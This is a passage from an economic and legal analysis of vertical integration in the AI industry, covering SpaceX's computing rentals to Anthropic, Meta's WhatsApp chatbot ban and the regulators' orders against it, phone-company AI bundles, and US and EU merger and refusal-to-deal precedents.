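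High rents for computing raise a rival's costs, but they are not foreclosure, since SpaceX would presumably charge a customer that isn't a competitor, such as a hospital, as much in the same shortage. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, about half of its total computing spending, and gave this as the main reason its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent. Anthropic does not name the seller, but SpaceX received $5.03 billion in the same quarter from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

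Anthropic would be most exposed in mid-2027. If SpaceX gave notice as early as the agreements allow, it could take back the first part of the capacity in early April and the rest by the end of May. Anthropic has other capacity arriving that year, but a further $213.8 billion of its commitments depend on suppliers' financing, buildings or permits, or can be cancelled by one side. It expects to pay nearly all of that sum after September 2027. SpaceX would be exposed too, because 34.5 per cent of its revenue came from Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop SpaceX before any other supplier, because it is the most expensive and the easiest to leave.

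SpaceX's bargaining position will depend on how fast other suppliers add computing capacity. Musk expects SpaceX to have 15 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which would be more than ten times its capacity in mid-2026. If other suppliers grew as fast, the shortage would ease and rents would fall. Otherwise, SpaceX would own a much larger share of the capacity that developers can get at short notice.

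### How Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft compare

Google, Amazon and Microsoft, like SpaceX, both compete with Anthropic and supply it with computing capacity. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed commitments of $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. All three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models, as Forlini (2026) describes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from its orders.

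Google probably has more to gain than SpaceX from refusing to supply Anthropic with computing capacity. Gemini came second in the ranking by web visits, so Google would capture more of Anthropic's customers than SpaceX would with Grok. But Google would find it harder to refuse, because Anthropic's contracts with the large cloud companies run longer than its contracts with SpaceX. Anthropic has said only of the SpaceX contracts that either side can end them on 90 days' notice. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it would bear part of any loss that a refusal caused.

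Owning shares in an AI developer can also give a cloud provider a reason to refuse computing capacity to that developer's rivals. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. If Microsoft refused capacity to Anthropic and the customers went to OpenAI, Microsoft would receive about 27 cents of each dollar of OpenAI's extra profit, even if nobody chose Microsoft's own models. It would also earn more from renting computing capacity to OpenAI.

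Anthropic has responded by moving partly into computing infrastructure. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, its partners provide land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment in them for $125.2 billion over five years. It has also spent years developing software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Only a very large developer can afford to protect itself in these ways.

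Smaller developers rely more on independent computing companies such as Lambda and Nscale, which have no leading models of their own. These companies generally have to borrow to build. One of Anthropic's commitments to Lambda, worth $34.9 billion, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building, and Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies without "substantial revenue independent of AI data centers", and he predicted that many independent computing companies would fail. He competes with them, so his account is not neutral. If he is right, developers without their own data centres will increasingly have to rent from companies that sell rival models.

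### Whether Starlink's profits pay for AI

Musk's remark about lenders describes a conglomerate's advantage in funding one business from another. SpaceX reports separate results for rockets, connectivity (mostly Starlink) and AI, which includes Grok, X, Cursor and the rented data centres. The table combines figures from Tunguz, jmaietta, Fortune, The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* and Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026).

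| Period | Connectivity: operating profit | AI: revenue | AI: operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.4bn | $3.2bn | −$6.4bn |
| January to March 2026 | $1.2bn | $0.8bn | −$2.5bn |
| April to June 2026 | $1.7bn | $2.6bn | −$1.3bn |
| July to September 2026 | $2.4bn | $7.6bn | Probably a profit |

The last entry is an inference. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, $0.42 billion more than its connectivity business earned, so rockets and AI together made a profit. The rocket business had been losing money, which suggests that the profit came from AI.

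Starlink's profit in 2025 equalled about 70 per cent of the AI segment's loss, so it helped to fund that segment, but it could not have paid for the data centres. The AI segment's capital spending was $12.7 billion that year and $15.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, more than nine times what the connectivity segment earned in that quarter. Company-wide capital spending was $19.6 billion in the third quarter and should reach $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth, according to *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026). Most of that money has to come from shareholders, lenders and tenants. Gerut reported that analysts expect SpaceX's debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

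Starlink probably matters more as reassurance for lenders than as a source of cash. A bank that doubts the future of AI can still expect repayment from the fees of millions of internet subscribers, and an independent computing company cannot offer lenders that income.

This does not amount to predatory pricing, at least in computing, because SpaceX has used the money to add capacity, which it rents to competitors at a high price. SpaceX does not publish separate accounts for Grok, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it sells Grok below cost, or how large the loss would be without the rental income. If Bloomberg is right about the unnamed customer, Anthropic supplied about two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue in the third quarter, so any subsidy for Grok would now come largely from one of its competitors.

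## Apps, phone networks and cars as routes to AI users

A company that controls an app, a phone network or cars that people use can favour its own AI product there. SpaceX, for example, can show Grok to everyone who opens X, but Grok still trails its main competitors.

A company that controls a route to users can make an AI product the default, which people get unless they choose something else. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. In an experiment published in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked American users of Google to choose a search engine, and Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. When the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. A company can also bundle the product with something people already buy, remove rival products from the route, or deny competitors the data that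 users generate.

### Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp

Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025. Italy's competition authority opened a case that July because Meta gave the assistant more prominence than competing services, according to AGCM's *A576* (2025). Rivals could still reach WhatsApp users at that point. For example, people could message ChatGPT because OpenAI used the interface that connects businesses such as airlines to WhatsApp.

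On 15 October 2025 Meta banned AI developers from WhatsApp's interface for businesses if AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality", as judged by Meta alone. An airline could keep a chatbot that rebooked flights, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. The ban applied immediately to new developers and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp. Meta also prohibited businesses from letting their AI suppliers train general models on data from the interface. This protects customers' privacy, but it also keeps the data from Meta's competitors.

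The Italian authority listed Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT, Perplexity and the Spanish assistant Luzia among the services affected, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*. Microsoft and OpenAI have many other ways to reach users, but Luzia and a smaller rival, Zapia, told Brazil's competition authority, CADE, that most of their Brazilian users came through WhatsApp.

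| Authority | Temporary orders | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Italy (AGCM) | Suspended the ban on 24 December 2025 | Closed its case in June 2026 |
| Brazil (CADE) | Suspended the ban on 12 January 2026; its tribunal upheld the order on 4 March | Upheld a fine of 250,000 reais a day in April, until Meta complies fully; main inquiry continues |
| European Union (Commission) | Ordered free access on 9 June 2026 | Main investigation continues; Meta has appealed |

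Meta responded to the Italian order by exempting phone numbers with an Italian country code. In Brazil it won a court injunction in January and applied the ban until a judge revoked the injunction on 3 March. On 4 March Meta readmitted chatbots in EU countries other than Italy, but for a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes this fee as equivalent in practice to the ban. The interim measures required Meta to restore the old terms within five working days and keep them until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest.

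Armellini (2026) reported in *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* that Italy dropped its case because the Commission's case now covers the country. Meta challenged the Commission's order in the EU's General Court in August, according to Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May. The court does not appear to have ruled. None of the three authorities has reached a final decision that Meta broke competition law. To issue a temporary order, they needed only preliminary evidence of a violation and a risk of harm that would be hard to reverse.

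#### Meta's defence

Meta argued that chatbots put an unexpected load on WhatsApp and pointed to three outages. In *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner*, which led CADE's tribunal to uphold the order, Gomes (2026) replied that Meta had offered no technical evidence linking the outages to chatbots. He also noted that Meta had let existing chatbots stay for three months after announcing the ban, and that nobody had reported damage in Italy since the order there.

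Meta also argued that chatbot developers don't need WhatsApp because they have their own apps and websites. This argument matters more than the one about outages, because Meta can do serious harm only if developers can't easily reach users without WhatsApp. WhatsApp has about 148 million users in Brazil, and Brazilian phone companies often don't count its traffic against a customer's data allowance. In those cases, a chatbot inside WhatsApp uses none of the allowance, while the same chatbot in its own app does. Gomes accepted that CADE could revise the order if most people turned out to use the developers' own apps.

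Meta's best argument is that chatbots use WhatsApp heavily without paying. It charges businesses for marketing messages, delivery notices and login codes, but not for replies to a customer who writes first, because it expects the same businesses to buy other messages. Chatbots only send replies, so they never buy the messages Meta charges for. After the June order, Meta complained that European companies that pay for WhatsApp were subsidising OpenAI (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

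That argument justifies a fee, but not a ban or an unlimited fee. Gomes cited reports that Meta's fee in Italy was about five euro cents a message. At that rate, a user who gets ten answers a day would cost a chatbot developer about €15 a month, close to the price of a typical AI subscription. If an answer has 400 tokens and a million tokens cost the developer €2, generating the answer costs 0.08 cents, and the fee is about 60 times that. Meta pays no such fee to anyone outside the company for its own assistant. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors". In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments about necessity, technical strain and the fee, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

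Meta may have had an incentive to exclude rival chatbots from WhatsApp because it earned nothing from their replies and so had no margin to lose. It would gain from a ban if even a few of the chatbots' users moved to Meta AI, unless losing the chatbots made people use WhatsApp less. Free access preserves this incentive, so the authorities have to keep enforcing their orders. A fee slightly above cost would weaken the incentive, but the authorities would then have to work out what a message costs Meta.

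### Free AI subscriptions from Indian phone companies

In 2016, India barred phone companies from charging different prices for data depending on its content, so they cannot exempt a favoured chatbot from data charges as Brazilian companies exempt WhatsApp. They can still give customers free chatbot subscriptions, and two of the largest have done so.

| Offer | Who could get it | Length | List price of the subscription | Free period ends |
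|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airtel with Perplexity Pro, from July 2025 | All of Airtel's roughly 360 million customers | 12 months | About 17,000 rupees | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| Jio with Google AI Pro (Gemini), from October 2025 | Customers on unlimited 5G plans, at first only those aged 18 to 25 | 18 months | 35,100 rupees | From the end of April 2027 |

The list prices overstate the value of what customers received. Jio's cheapest eligible plan cost 349 rupees for 28 days, or about 6,800 rupees over 18 months, so the list price of the free Gemini subscription was five times the price of the phone service. Few of those customers would have paid that much for Gemini.

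Take-up was uneven. Sensor Tower, an app-analytics firm, estimated in December 2025 that more than a third of Perplexity's daily users worldwide were in India, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Gemini had about 17 million daily users there, about 2 million (roughly 15 per cent) more than before the Jio offer, while Jio had more than 230 million 5G customers. The Gemini estimate covers only the first weeks of the offer, and Google released a new version of Gemini in that time, which probably accounts for part of the increase.

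ChatGPT had about 73 million daily users in India at the time, without a phone company's backing. OpenAI gave a year of its cheaper paid plan, ChatGPT Go, to anyone in India who signed up from 4 November 2025. Neither bundle therefore shut out the leading assistant. A start-up that cannot afford to give its product away for a year is more vulnerable, and could struggle even if every phone customer remained free to install its app.

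It is too early to know whether Jio's customers will stay, because no customer's 18 months have run out yet. Airtel's first free subscriptions expired in July 2026, but neither Airtel nor Perplexity appears to have published how many customers went on to pay or how many kept using the free version.

### Grok on X and in Tesla cars

SpaceX reported that X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, and that 117 million of them (21 per cent) used Grok's features. The share among X's users is probably lower, because the 117 million include people who use only the separate Grok app. If 40 million people used only that app, for example, X would have 510 million users, of whom 77 million (15 per cent) used Grok.

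Someone who taps a button once to have a post explained may count as a monthly user, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people rely on Grok. Meta similarly reported a billion monthly users of Meta AI in May 2025, when about 3.4 billion people used at least one of its apps each day. When an assistant is built into a popular app, a large minority of the app's users evidently try it, but Grok's low rank suggests that many of them do most of their AI work elsewhere.

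X is also a weaker bottleneck than WhatsApp. Few people need X to reach an AI assistant, and a rival that cannot appear there can still advertise elsewhere, publish an app or make a deal with a phone maker. In August 2025, xAI, now SpaceX's AI business, sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's place in the iPhone's software unfairly kept Grok from users.

Tesla began adding Grok to its American cars in July 2025. Drivers cannot replace it with another built-in assistant, though they can talk to others on their phones. In China, Tesla uses assistants from ByteDance and DeepSeek instead, so its cars could technically offer a choice elsewhere. Grok's reach through cars is small compared with ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025, because Tesla has built roughly 10 million cars and many of the older ones cannot run Grok. Cars could matter more if people came to rely on an assistant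 that controlled navigation, charging and robotaxis, which would be hard for a phone app to match.

#### What exclusive access to X posts adds

In June 2025, just over two months after xAI bought it, X prohibited developers from using its posts to train large AI models. Since 2023, X had been suing companies that copied its posts, and other sites were also restricting AI developers, so the change may not have been foreclosure. The exclusivity is also incomplete, because a federal judge in California held in May 2024 that X could not use its terms of service to stop the copying of public posts whose copyright belongs to its users.

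X's posts are plentiful but not very valuable as training material. If each of the 350 million daily posts has 30 tokens, a year of posts contains about 3.8 trillion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Many posts are repetitive, automated or hard to understand without the conversation around them, and developers can get examples of ordinary language from other sources.

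The posts are more useful for answering questions about the past hour. Grok can search them for reports of an earthquake or a football transfer before a news site has written an article. That advantage shrinks once other sites repeat the news, and posts are often wrong. Researchers could measure the advantage by asking Grok and its rivals the same questions about breaking events every few minutes and recording which answers were correct.

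Keeping the posts exclusive costs SpaceX little. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content. If X could charge a similar price, SpaceX would give up $5 million a month for each customer it refused, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic pays it for computing. SpaceX could therefore profit from exclusivity even if the posts improved Grok only slightly.

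### Starlink as a route to AI users

There is no public evidence that Starlink has blocked or slowed a rival AI service or prioritized Grok's traffic. SpaceX uses Grok to answer Starlink customers' support questions, but customers can use any assistant they like. In January 2026 Starlink changed its privacy policy so that customers' personal data can be used to train AI models unless they opt out. This could give SpaceX data that its competitors lack, though the policy also allows Starlink to share the data with other companies.

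SpaceX would probably lose money if it blocked rival AI services on Starlink. Based on the earnings figures for the third quarter of 2026, Starlink makes about $86 a month per subscriber before some costs. If it blocked ChatGPT and a fifth of its households bought Grok at $30 a month, SpaceX would gain at most $6 a month per household. It would lose more than that if over 7 per cent of households cancelled Starlink. Offering subscribers Grok for free would be a safer way to favour it, but that would reach only Starlink's 13.6 million subscribers.

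### How to tell a discount from an exclusion

A bundle is a price cut if customers pay less and can still use rival products on the same terms as before. It shuts rivals out if they lose access to customers they cannot reach another way, or lose too many sales to cover their fixed costs. A price of zero does not by itself show that rivals are shut out. Google's free subscriptions in India were below cost while they lasted, but OpenAI could match them.

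Meta exempted Italian phone numbers from its ban on rival WhatsApp chatbots, so from 15 January 2026 Spanish users lost those chatbots while Italian users kept them. Researchers could compare Luzia's active users in the two countries, across WhatsApp and its own app, in the weeks before Meta's fees took effect. WhatsApp was only a convenience if Spanish users moved to Luzia's app, but if Luzia lost them and Meta AI gained them, WhatsApp was a bottleneck and the ban harmed competition. Meta and the chatbot developers should have these figures in their private records.

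Researchers could run a similar test in India, where Airtel gave its customers Perplexity and Jio did not. They could compare how many of each company's customers use Perplexity in the spring of 2027, after Airtel's last free subscriptions have ended. A lasting gap would mean that the offer had changed people's habits. To tell whether the offer had also harmed competition, researchers would need to know whether Airtel's customers had stopped using other assistants, and whether Perplexity or Airtel had since raised its prices.

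## Court and agency decisions on vertical integration

The three authorities that ordered Meta to readmit rival chatbots needed only preliminary evidence. An American agency has to prove its case in court to block a merger permanently or to stop a monopolist from shutting out rivals. It can use merger law, which concerns the probable effects of a deal, or monopolisation law, which concerns what a dominant firm has done.

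### The two American routes

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The agency must define a market and show a reasonable probability of substantial harm to competition in that market, but it does not have to show that a monopoly already exists. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes a reasonable probability as more than a mere possibility but less than a certainty.

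In a horizontal merger case, a large increase in the concentration index in a concentrated market creates a presumption of harm, which the companies must then rebut. A vertical merger leaves the index unchanged, so the agency has to prove harm from the facts of the industry.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits monopolisation. Under the Supreme Court's Grinnell decision of 1966, the plaintiff must prove that a firm has monopoly power and that it won or kept this power through exclusionary conduct, not through a better product, skill or luck. Courts usually look for a lasting market share of about two-thirds or more in a market that is hard to enter. A firm without a monopoly can be liable for attempting to get one if it intended to monopolise the market and had a dangerous probability of succeeding.

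Section 2 of the Sherman Act is much harder to use against a past merger. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it to challenge Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. By the time of the trial, TikTok had changed the market, and Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta holds a monopoly in social media. The FTC appealed in January 2026. The leading AI developers have overtaken one another faster than social networks did, so an agency that waits for proof of harm in AI could easily face the same difficulty.

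Companies must generally notify the agencies of deals worth more than $133.9 million and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. According to Chambers, a reorganisation usually needs no filing if the same person or company controls the businesses before and after it. The agencies don't formally approve deals, and they can challenge one years later, even if they allowed it or never reviewed it.

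The FTC used to ask a federal court to pause a merger while the agency tried the case before its own judge. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that it will now bring merger challenges only in federal court, according to Mondaq's *FTC's New Litigation Strategy Sticks*. This means seeking a permanent injunction, which requires more evidence than a pause, as Mondaq noted when the change began. The agency has already blocked Henkel's $725 million bid for the glue brand Liquid Nails this way, but that case was horizontal because Henkel sold competing glues.

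### The current guidelines and the European test

Merger guidelines explain how an authority assesses deals. In the United States they don't bind the courts, though judges often cite them. The Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines, as WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reported, and the agencies were still using them in July 2026. Ferguson justified keeping them by saying that businesses and courts need stability across administrations, according to JD Supra's *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect*.

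Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies consider whether a merged firm could limit rivals' access to something they use to compete, and whether it would have an incentive to do so. If the firm supplies more than half of that input, the agencies will generally infer that it has, or is close to having, monopoly power over the input. SpaceX would exceed that share of the launch market if Chinese and Russian rockets were excluded.

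The European Union prohibits mergers that would "significantly impede effective competition". The European Commission adopted new guidelines in December 2026, which apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). They replace separate texts of 2004 for horizontal mergers and 2008 for all others. The April draft, which lawyers expected to change little (Weil's *Scale on Up* (2026) is one example), keeps the three-part test for foreclosure from 2008. The Commission must prove every part:

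- **Ability.** The merged firm has the technical means to restrict rivals and significant market power in at least one of the markets, and rivals have no quick and effective response.
- **Incentive.** Restricting rivals would be profitable for the merged firm as a whole, now or later.
- **Effect.** The restriction would significantly harm competition, and not only one competitor.

The European Commission's draft merger guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), use "vertical arithmetic" to assess whether a merged firm would have an incentive to foreclose rivals. The calculation is based on how many of a rival's customers would leave and how many of those would go to the merged firm. It doesn't need to be precise, because the Commission can also rely on internal documents and past conduct.

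Under the draft, a merged firm worsens rivals' access if it reserves for its own business an improvement that rivals could have expected without the merger. An AI developer could therefore foreclose rival apps without slowing their service. The draft also covers foreclosure several layers away, for example by a launch company that expects to gain customers in AI applications.

The Commission gives little weight to supply contracts, because they expire and the parties can renegotiate them. A contract would count as a safeguard only if it covered every practical way of harming a rival, the rival could detect a breach and prove it in court, and the court could correct it in time. ERT (2026), a group of large European companies, objected that such contracts are not so easy to renegotiate. It also wanted the Commission to require dominance, a higher threshold than significant market power, because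 it considers vertical mergers inherently less harmful.

### When a monopolist must deal with its rivals

Merger law cannot help a rival if the integrated firm built its businesses rather than buying them. The rival then has to argue that a monopolist must do business with it. American courts accepted this argument in a widening range of cases for most of the twentieth century, but have since become much more sceptical.

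The Terminal Railroad case of 1912 concerned St. Louis, where about two dozen railways met and trains had to cross the Mississippi. Fourteen of the railways jointly owned an association that had bought the two railway bridges, the main ferry and the terminals. The Supreme Court found that no railway could practically serve the city without these facilities. It allowed the association to continue on condition that it admit any other railway on fair terms and serve non-members on nearly equal terms.

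The railways had created this bottleneck by buying facilities that used to compete. In the Otter Tail case of 1973, the Court extended the duty to a single firm that owned its network. Otter Tail Power supplied electricity in 465 of the 510 towns in its area of Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns decided to run their own local systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other producers over its lines. The Court ruled four to three that the company had used its control of transmission to protect its retail monopoly. At the time, federal regulators could not order a utility to carry other producers' power, so the towns had no other effective remedy.

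Lower courts developed these cases into the "essential facilities" doctrine. A plaintiff had to show that a monopolist controlled a facility that a competitor could not reasonably duplicate, and had denied access it could feasibly have given. The Supreme Court went further in 1985, when it upheld a verdict against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains. The company had ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth mountain, then refused to sell its rival tickets even at the full retail price. The Court ruled against the company because it had given up profitable sales without a convincing business reason.

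The Supreme Court sharply narrowed the duty to deal with rivals in Trinko in 2004. Congress had required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, and Verizon filled competitors' orders late. Regulators made Verizon pay penalties, and a customer of one competitor also sued under the Sherman Act. The Court rejected the claim because Verizon had never offered these services voluntarily, so its conduct did not suggest that it was giving up profit to exclude rivals. The Court described the Aspen decision as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and noted that it had never endorsed the essential facilities doctrine.

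The Court worried that forced sharing would discourage investment, both by the owner and by rivals that might otherwise build their own facilities. It also worried that judges would have to set prices and supervise service, which it thought regulators do better. The Court distinguished the Otter Tail case, in which the power company already sold the same service to other customers.

A footnote in Trinko may matter more for AI. Under it, a monopolist that uses its power in one market to gain an advantage in another is liable for monopolising the second market only if it has a dangerous probability of doing so.

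Plaintiffs can still win some cases. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that a jury should decide whether Duke Energy had illegally shut out a rival power producer, NTE. Duke had cancelled the grid connection for NTE's planned plant while offering a large discount to a city that NTE hoped to supply. The court considered Duke's conduct as a whole rather than treating it as a simple refusal to deal.

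European law is more favourable to rivals than US law. The Commission's September 2026 guidelines on abuse of dominance cover refusal to supply and margin squeeze, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair competition* (2026). In a margin squeeze, an integrated firm sets the price of an input so close to the price of its final product that rivals who buy the input can't make a profit. If the firm sells capacity for $60 and its own AI service for $65, a rival that buys the capacity and spends another $10 turning it into a service can't match that price without losing money. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a margin squeeze is legal if the firm has no duty to sell the input and its retail price isn't predatory.

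### Conditions on rocket and missile mergers

In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin proposed to combine their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The venture would have a monopoly on launching the US government's medium and heavy satellites, because no other company could launch them. The Department of Defense still supported it because it expected more reliable access to space.

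SpaceX, which was three years old and had not yet reached orbit, sued to stop the two companies from excluding it. A judge dismissed the case because SpaceX was not ready to compete.

The FTC allowed Boeing and Lockheed Martin to form the launch company United Launch Alliance (ULA) in 2006 under a consent order, a settlement with binding conditions. Both parents also made satellites, so ULA had to work with all makers of government satellites on equivalent terms. When the parents chose a rocket for a government satellite, they had to give every launch company equal consideration. ULA and its parents also had to protect confidential information they received from competing satellite and launch companies. The Department of Defense appointed an officer to check compliance.

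These conditions addressed the vertical part of the deal but did not limit ULA's prices or replace the competition between Boeing and Lockheed. ULA kept its monopoly on these launches until SpaceX qualified for them in 2015.

Northrop Grumman's $7.8 billion purchase of Orbital ATK in 2018 raised a similar problem in missiles. Only Orbital ATK and Aerojet Rocketdyne could supply the solid rocket motors for many American missiles, and Northrop competed to build the missiles. The FTC's order required Northrop to sell motors to its competitors without discrimination. It also barred the motor business from sharing information about rival missile makers with Northrop's missile teams, and barred the missile teams from sharing information about Aerojet with the motor business. The Department of Defense again appointed a compliance officer.

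In 2019, soon after the order, Boeing withdrew from the competition to replace America's land-based nuclear missiles, complaining that owning the motor business gave Northrop an unfair cost advantage. Northrop won the first $13.3 billion contract in 2020 as the only bidder. The FTC looked into Northrop's compliance but has not announced a violation. A firm that designs a missile and its motor together may produce a cheaper missile, and requiring it to sell motors on equal terms cannot give competitors that saving. The FTC has since sought public comment on a petition to modify the order.

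Lockheed agreed to buy Aerojet for $4.4 billion in December 2020. The FTC sued in January 2022, arguing that Lockheed could use Aerojet, the last independent supplier of several kinds of missile propulsion, to harm other missile makers. Lockheed had hoped to settle on conditions like Northrop's, but the FTC no longer trusted such conditions, and Lockheed abandoned the deal within three weeks of the suit, before any court ruled on it. In 2023 the FTC let L3Harris, another defence company, buy Aerojet. Aerojet was as much of a bottleneck as before, but the outcome differed because L3Harris did not compete with Aerojet's main customers to build missiles.

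### Four mergers in technology and media

The Department of Justice tried to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, worth about $85 billion, arguing that the merger would give AT&T more bargaining power over rival distributors. Time Warner's Turner division owned channels such as CNN, and AT&T owned DirecTV. If a rival distributor lost Turner's channels in a dispute, some of its viewers would switch to DirecTV, so the merged firm could hold out for higher fees. The government's economist, Carl Shapiro, estimated that rivals would pay $587 million more a year, while the end of double marginalisation would save AT&T's customers $352 million.

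Judge Richard Leon rejected the case in 2018. He found that the estimate relied on doubtful figures for how many viewers would leave a distributor that lost the channels. AT&T's economist had found no significant rise in fees after earlier mergers of this kind, though regulators had imposed conditions on some of them. Turner had also offered distributors seven years of arbitration over fees and promised not to withdraw its channels during a dispute. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2019. It accepted that a merger can raise prices through bargaining, but agreed that the government had not proved this one would.

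Microsoft won its case for similar reasons. It had agreed to buy the games company Activision Blizzard for $69 billion, and the FTC argued that Microsoft would withhold the game Call of Duty from Sony's PlayStation or offer Sony a worse version. Robin Lee, one of the economists behind the cable television study, testified for the FTC. In his calculation, he assumed that a fifth of the PlayStation players who lost the game would move to Microsoft's Xbox. In 2023, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found too little support for that figure. She noted that Microsoft earned a great deal from PlayStation players, had no internal plan to withhold the game, and had promised several rivals access to it for ten years.

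An appeals court upheld her decision in May 2025, and the FTC dropped the case. Britain's competition authority had blocked the deal to protect competition in games streamed from data centres, a small market that it expected to grow. It approved the deal after Microsoft agreed to sell the streaming rights to the games company Ubisoft. The sale was a structural remedy, because rivals would no longer depend on Microsoft's promises for those rights.

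The FTC had more success against Illumina, whose machines read DNA. In 2021 Illumina paid $7.1 billion for Grail, which was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Grail's rivals were developing similar tests and could not replace Illumina's machines. The FTC argued that Illumina would raise these rivals' costs or give them worse service because it could earn far more from cancer tests than from supplying machines.

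Illumina offered its customers a 12-year contract with guaranteed access and prices. In December 2023 an appeals court held that substantial evidence supported the FTC's finding that Illumina's purchase of Grail would probably harm competition, even though most of the competing tests were still in development. The court sent the case back because the FTC had required Illumina to show that the contract would remove the harm completely, when it needed to show only that the harm would no longer be substantial. Illumina chose to give up Grail anyway, and completed the separation in 2024.

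The closest precedent in AI is Nvidia's $40 billion bid for Arm, which SoftBank owned. Arm licenses processor designs to companies that compete with one another, including Nvidia's rivals in chips for data centres and cars. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could give those rivals worse terms and exploit the confidential plans they shared with Arm. British and European authorities had similar concerns. Nvidia abandoned the bid in February 2022, before any court had weighed the evidence, so it is unclear whether a judge would have accepted the FTC's argument.

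Companies' promises influenced the outcome in several of these cases, and American judges distrust promises that nobody can enforce. Ferguson's *Litigating the Fix Workshop Remarks* cites a publishing merger in which the court dismissed the buyer's plan for internal bidding as an "unenforceable promise". According to Perlman's *FTC Looks For Ways To Avoid 'Litigating The Fix'* (2026), Ferguson also complained in May 2026 that companies offer settlements too late for the agency to assess. The agencies generally prefer that companies sell a business, but Chambers reports that the Trump administration is more willing than its predecessor to settle merger cases.

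### What this means for an owner of launch or power

The table compares these decisions with an AI company that owns rockets or power plants.

| Decision | Facts that match | Facts that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Railroad | Rivals cannot quickly build a rocket or a large power plant | AI developers can still build on the ground and in other regions |
| Otter Tail | SpaceX already sells launches to outside customers | Otter Tail owned the power lines, while most AI companies own only generators |
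| Trinko | Regulators already oversee access to electricity grids | SpaceX offered launches voluntarily, without a law that required it |
| ULA | A launch company has its own satellites | One government department bought the launches and could supervise the order |
| Illumina–Grail | The competing products are still in development | Grail's rivals had no substitute for Illumina's machines |
| AT&T–Time Warner | Supplier and customer negotiate individual contracts | Turner offered seven years of protection, but SpaceX can end Anthropic's contracts on 90 days' notice from 2027 |

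Section 7 of the Clayton Act fits a purchase such as SpaceX's of xAI better than section 2 of the Sherman Act does. The agency would have to show only that rivals' loss of access to launches would probably weaken competition in AI substantially, not that Grok could become a monopoly. Under Illumina, the harm can be in a market that barely exists. But the agency would still have to explain why an AI developer needs to compute in orbit when computing on the ground costs less. In earlier merger cases, judges rejected estimates based on real television viewers and video game players, and they would probably be stricter about estimates for orbital data centres that nobody has built.

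If SpaceX later refused to launch a rival's data-centre satellites and the rival sued under section 2, the rival could point out that SpaceX sells the same service to others, as Otter Tail did. Its case would be stronger if SpaceX had previously launched for it and gave up a profitable contract to stop. Under Trinko, the rival would also have to show that SpaceX was dangerously close to a monopoly in AI, and a company whose assistant is in fifth place is far from that. It might do better to argue that the refusal protected a monopoly in launch, for example by weakening a customer that was developing its own rocket.

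Amazon would have a better claim against SpaceX for refusing to launch its internet satellites than an AI developer would if it were refused a launch, because Starlink leads the satellite internet market by a wide margin. A delay would be much harder to challenge than a refusal, because SpaceX could blame a full schedule.

A monopoly case would be weaker against the owner of a power plant than against a rocket company. The 690-megawatt plant in the earlier example has only 5.5 per cent of its region's capacity, so its owner would not have monopoly power. Otter Tail would be relevant if an AI company owned the transmission lines, or if a utility that owned them entered the AI business, and then refused to connect competing data centres. Since 1996 federal rules have required most owners of transmission lines to carry other producers' power, so an American court might follow Trinko and leave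 the dispute to regulators.

#### Purely conglomerate mergers

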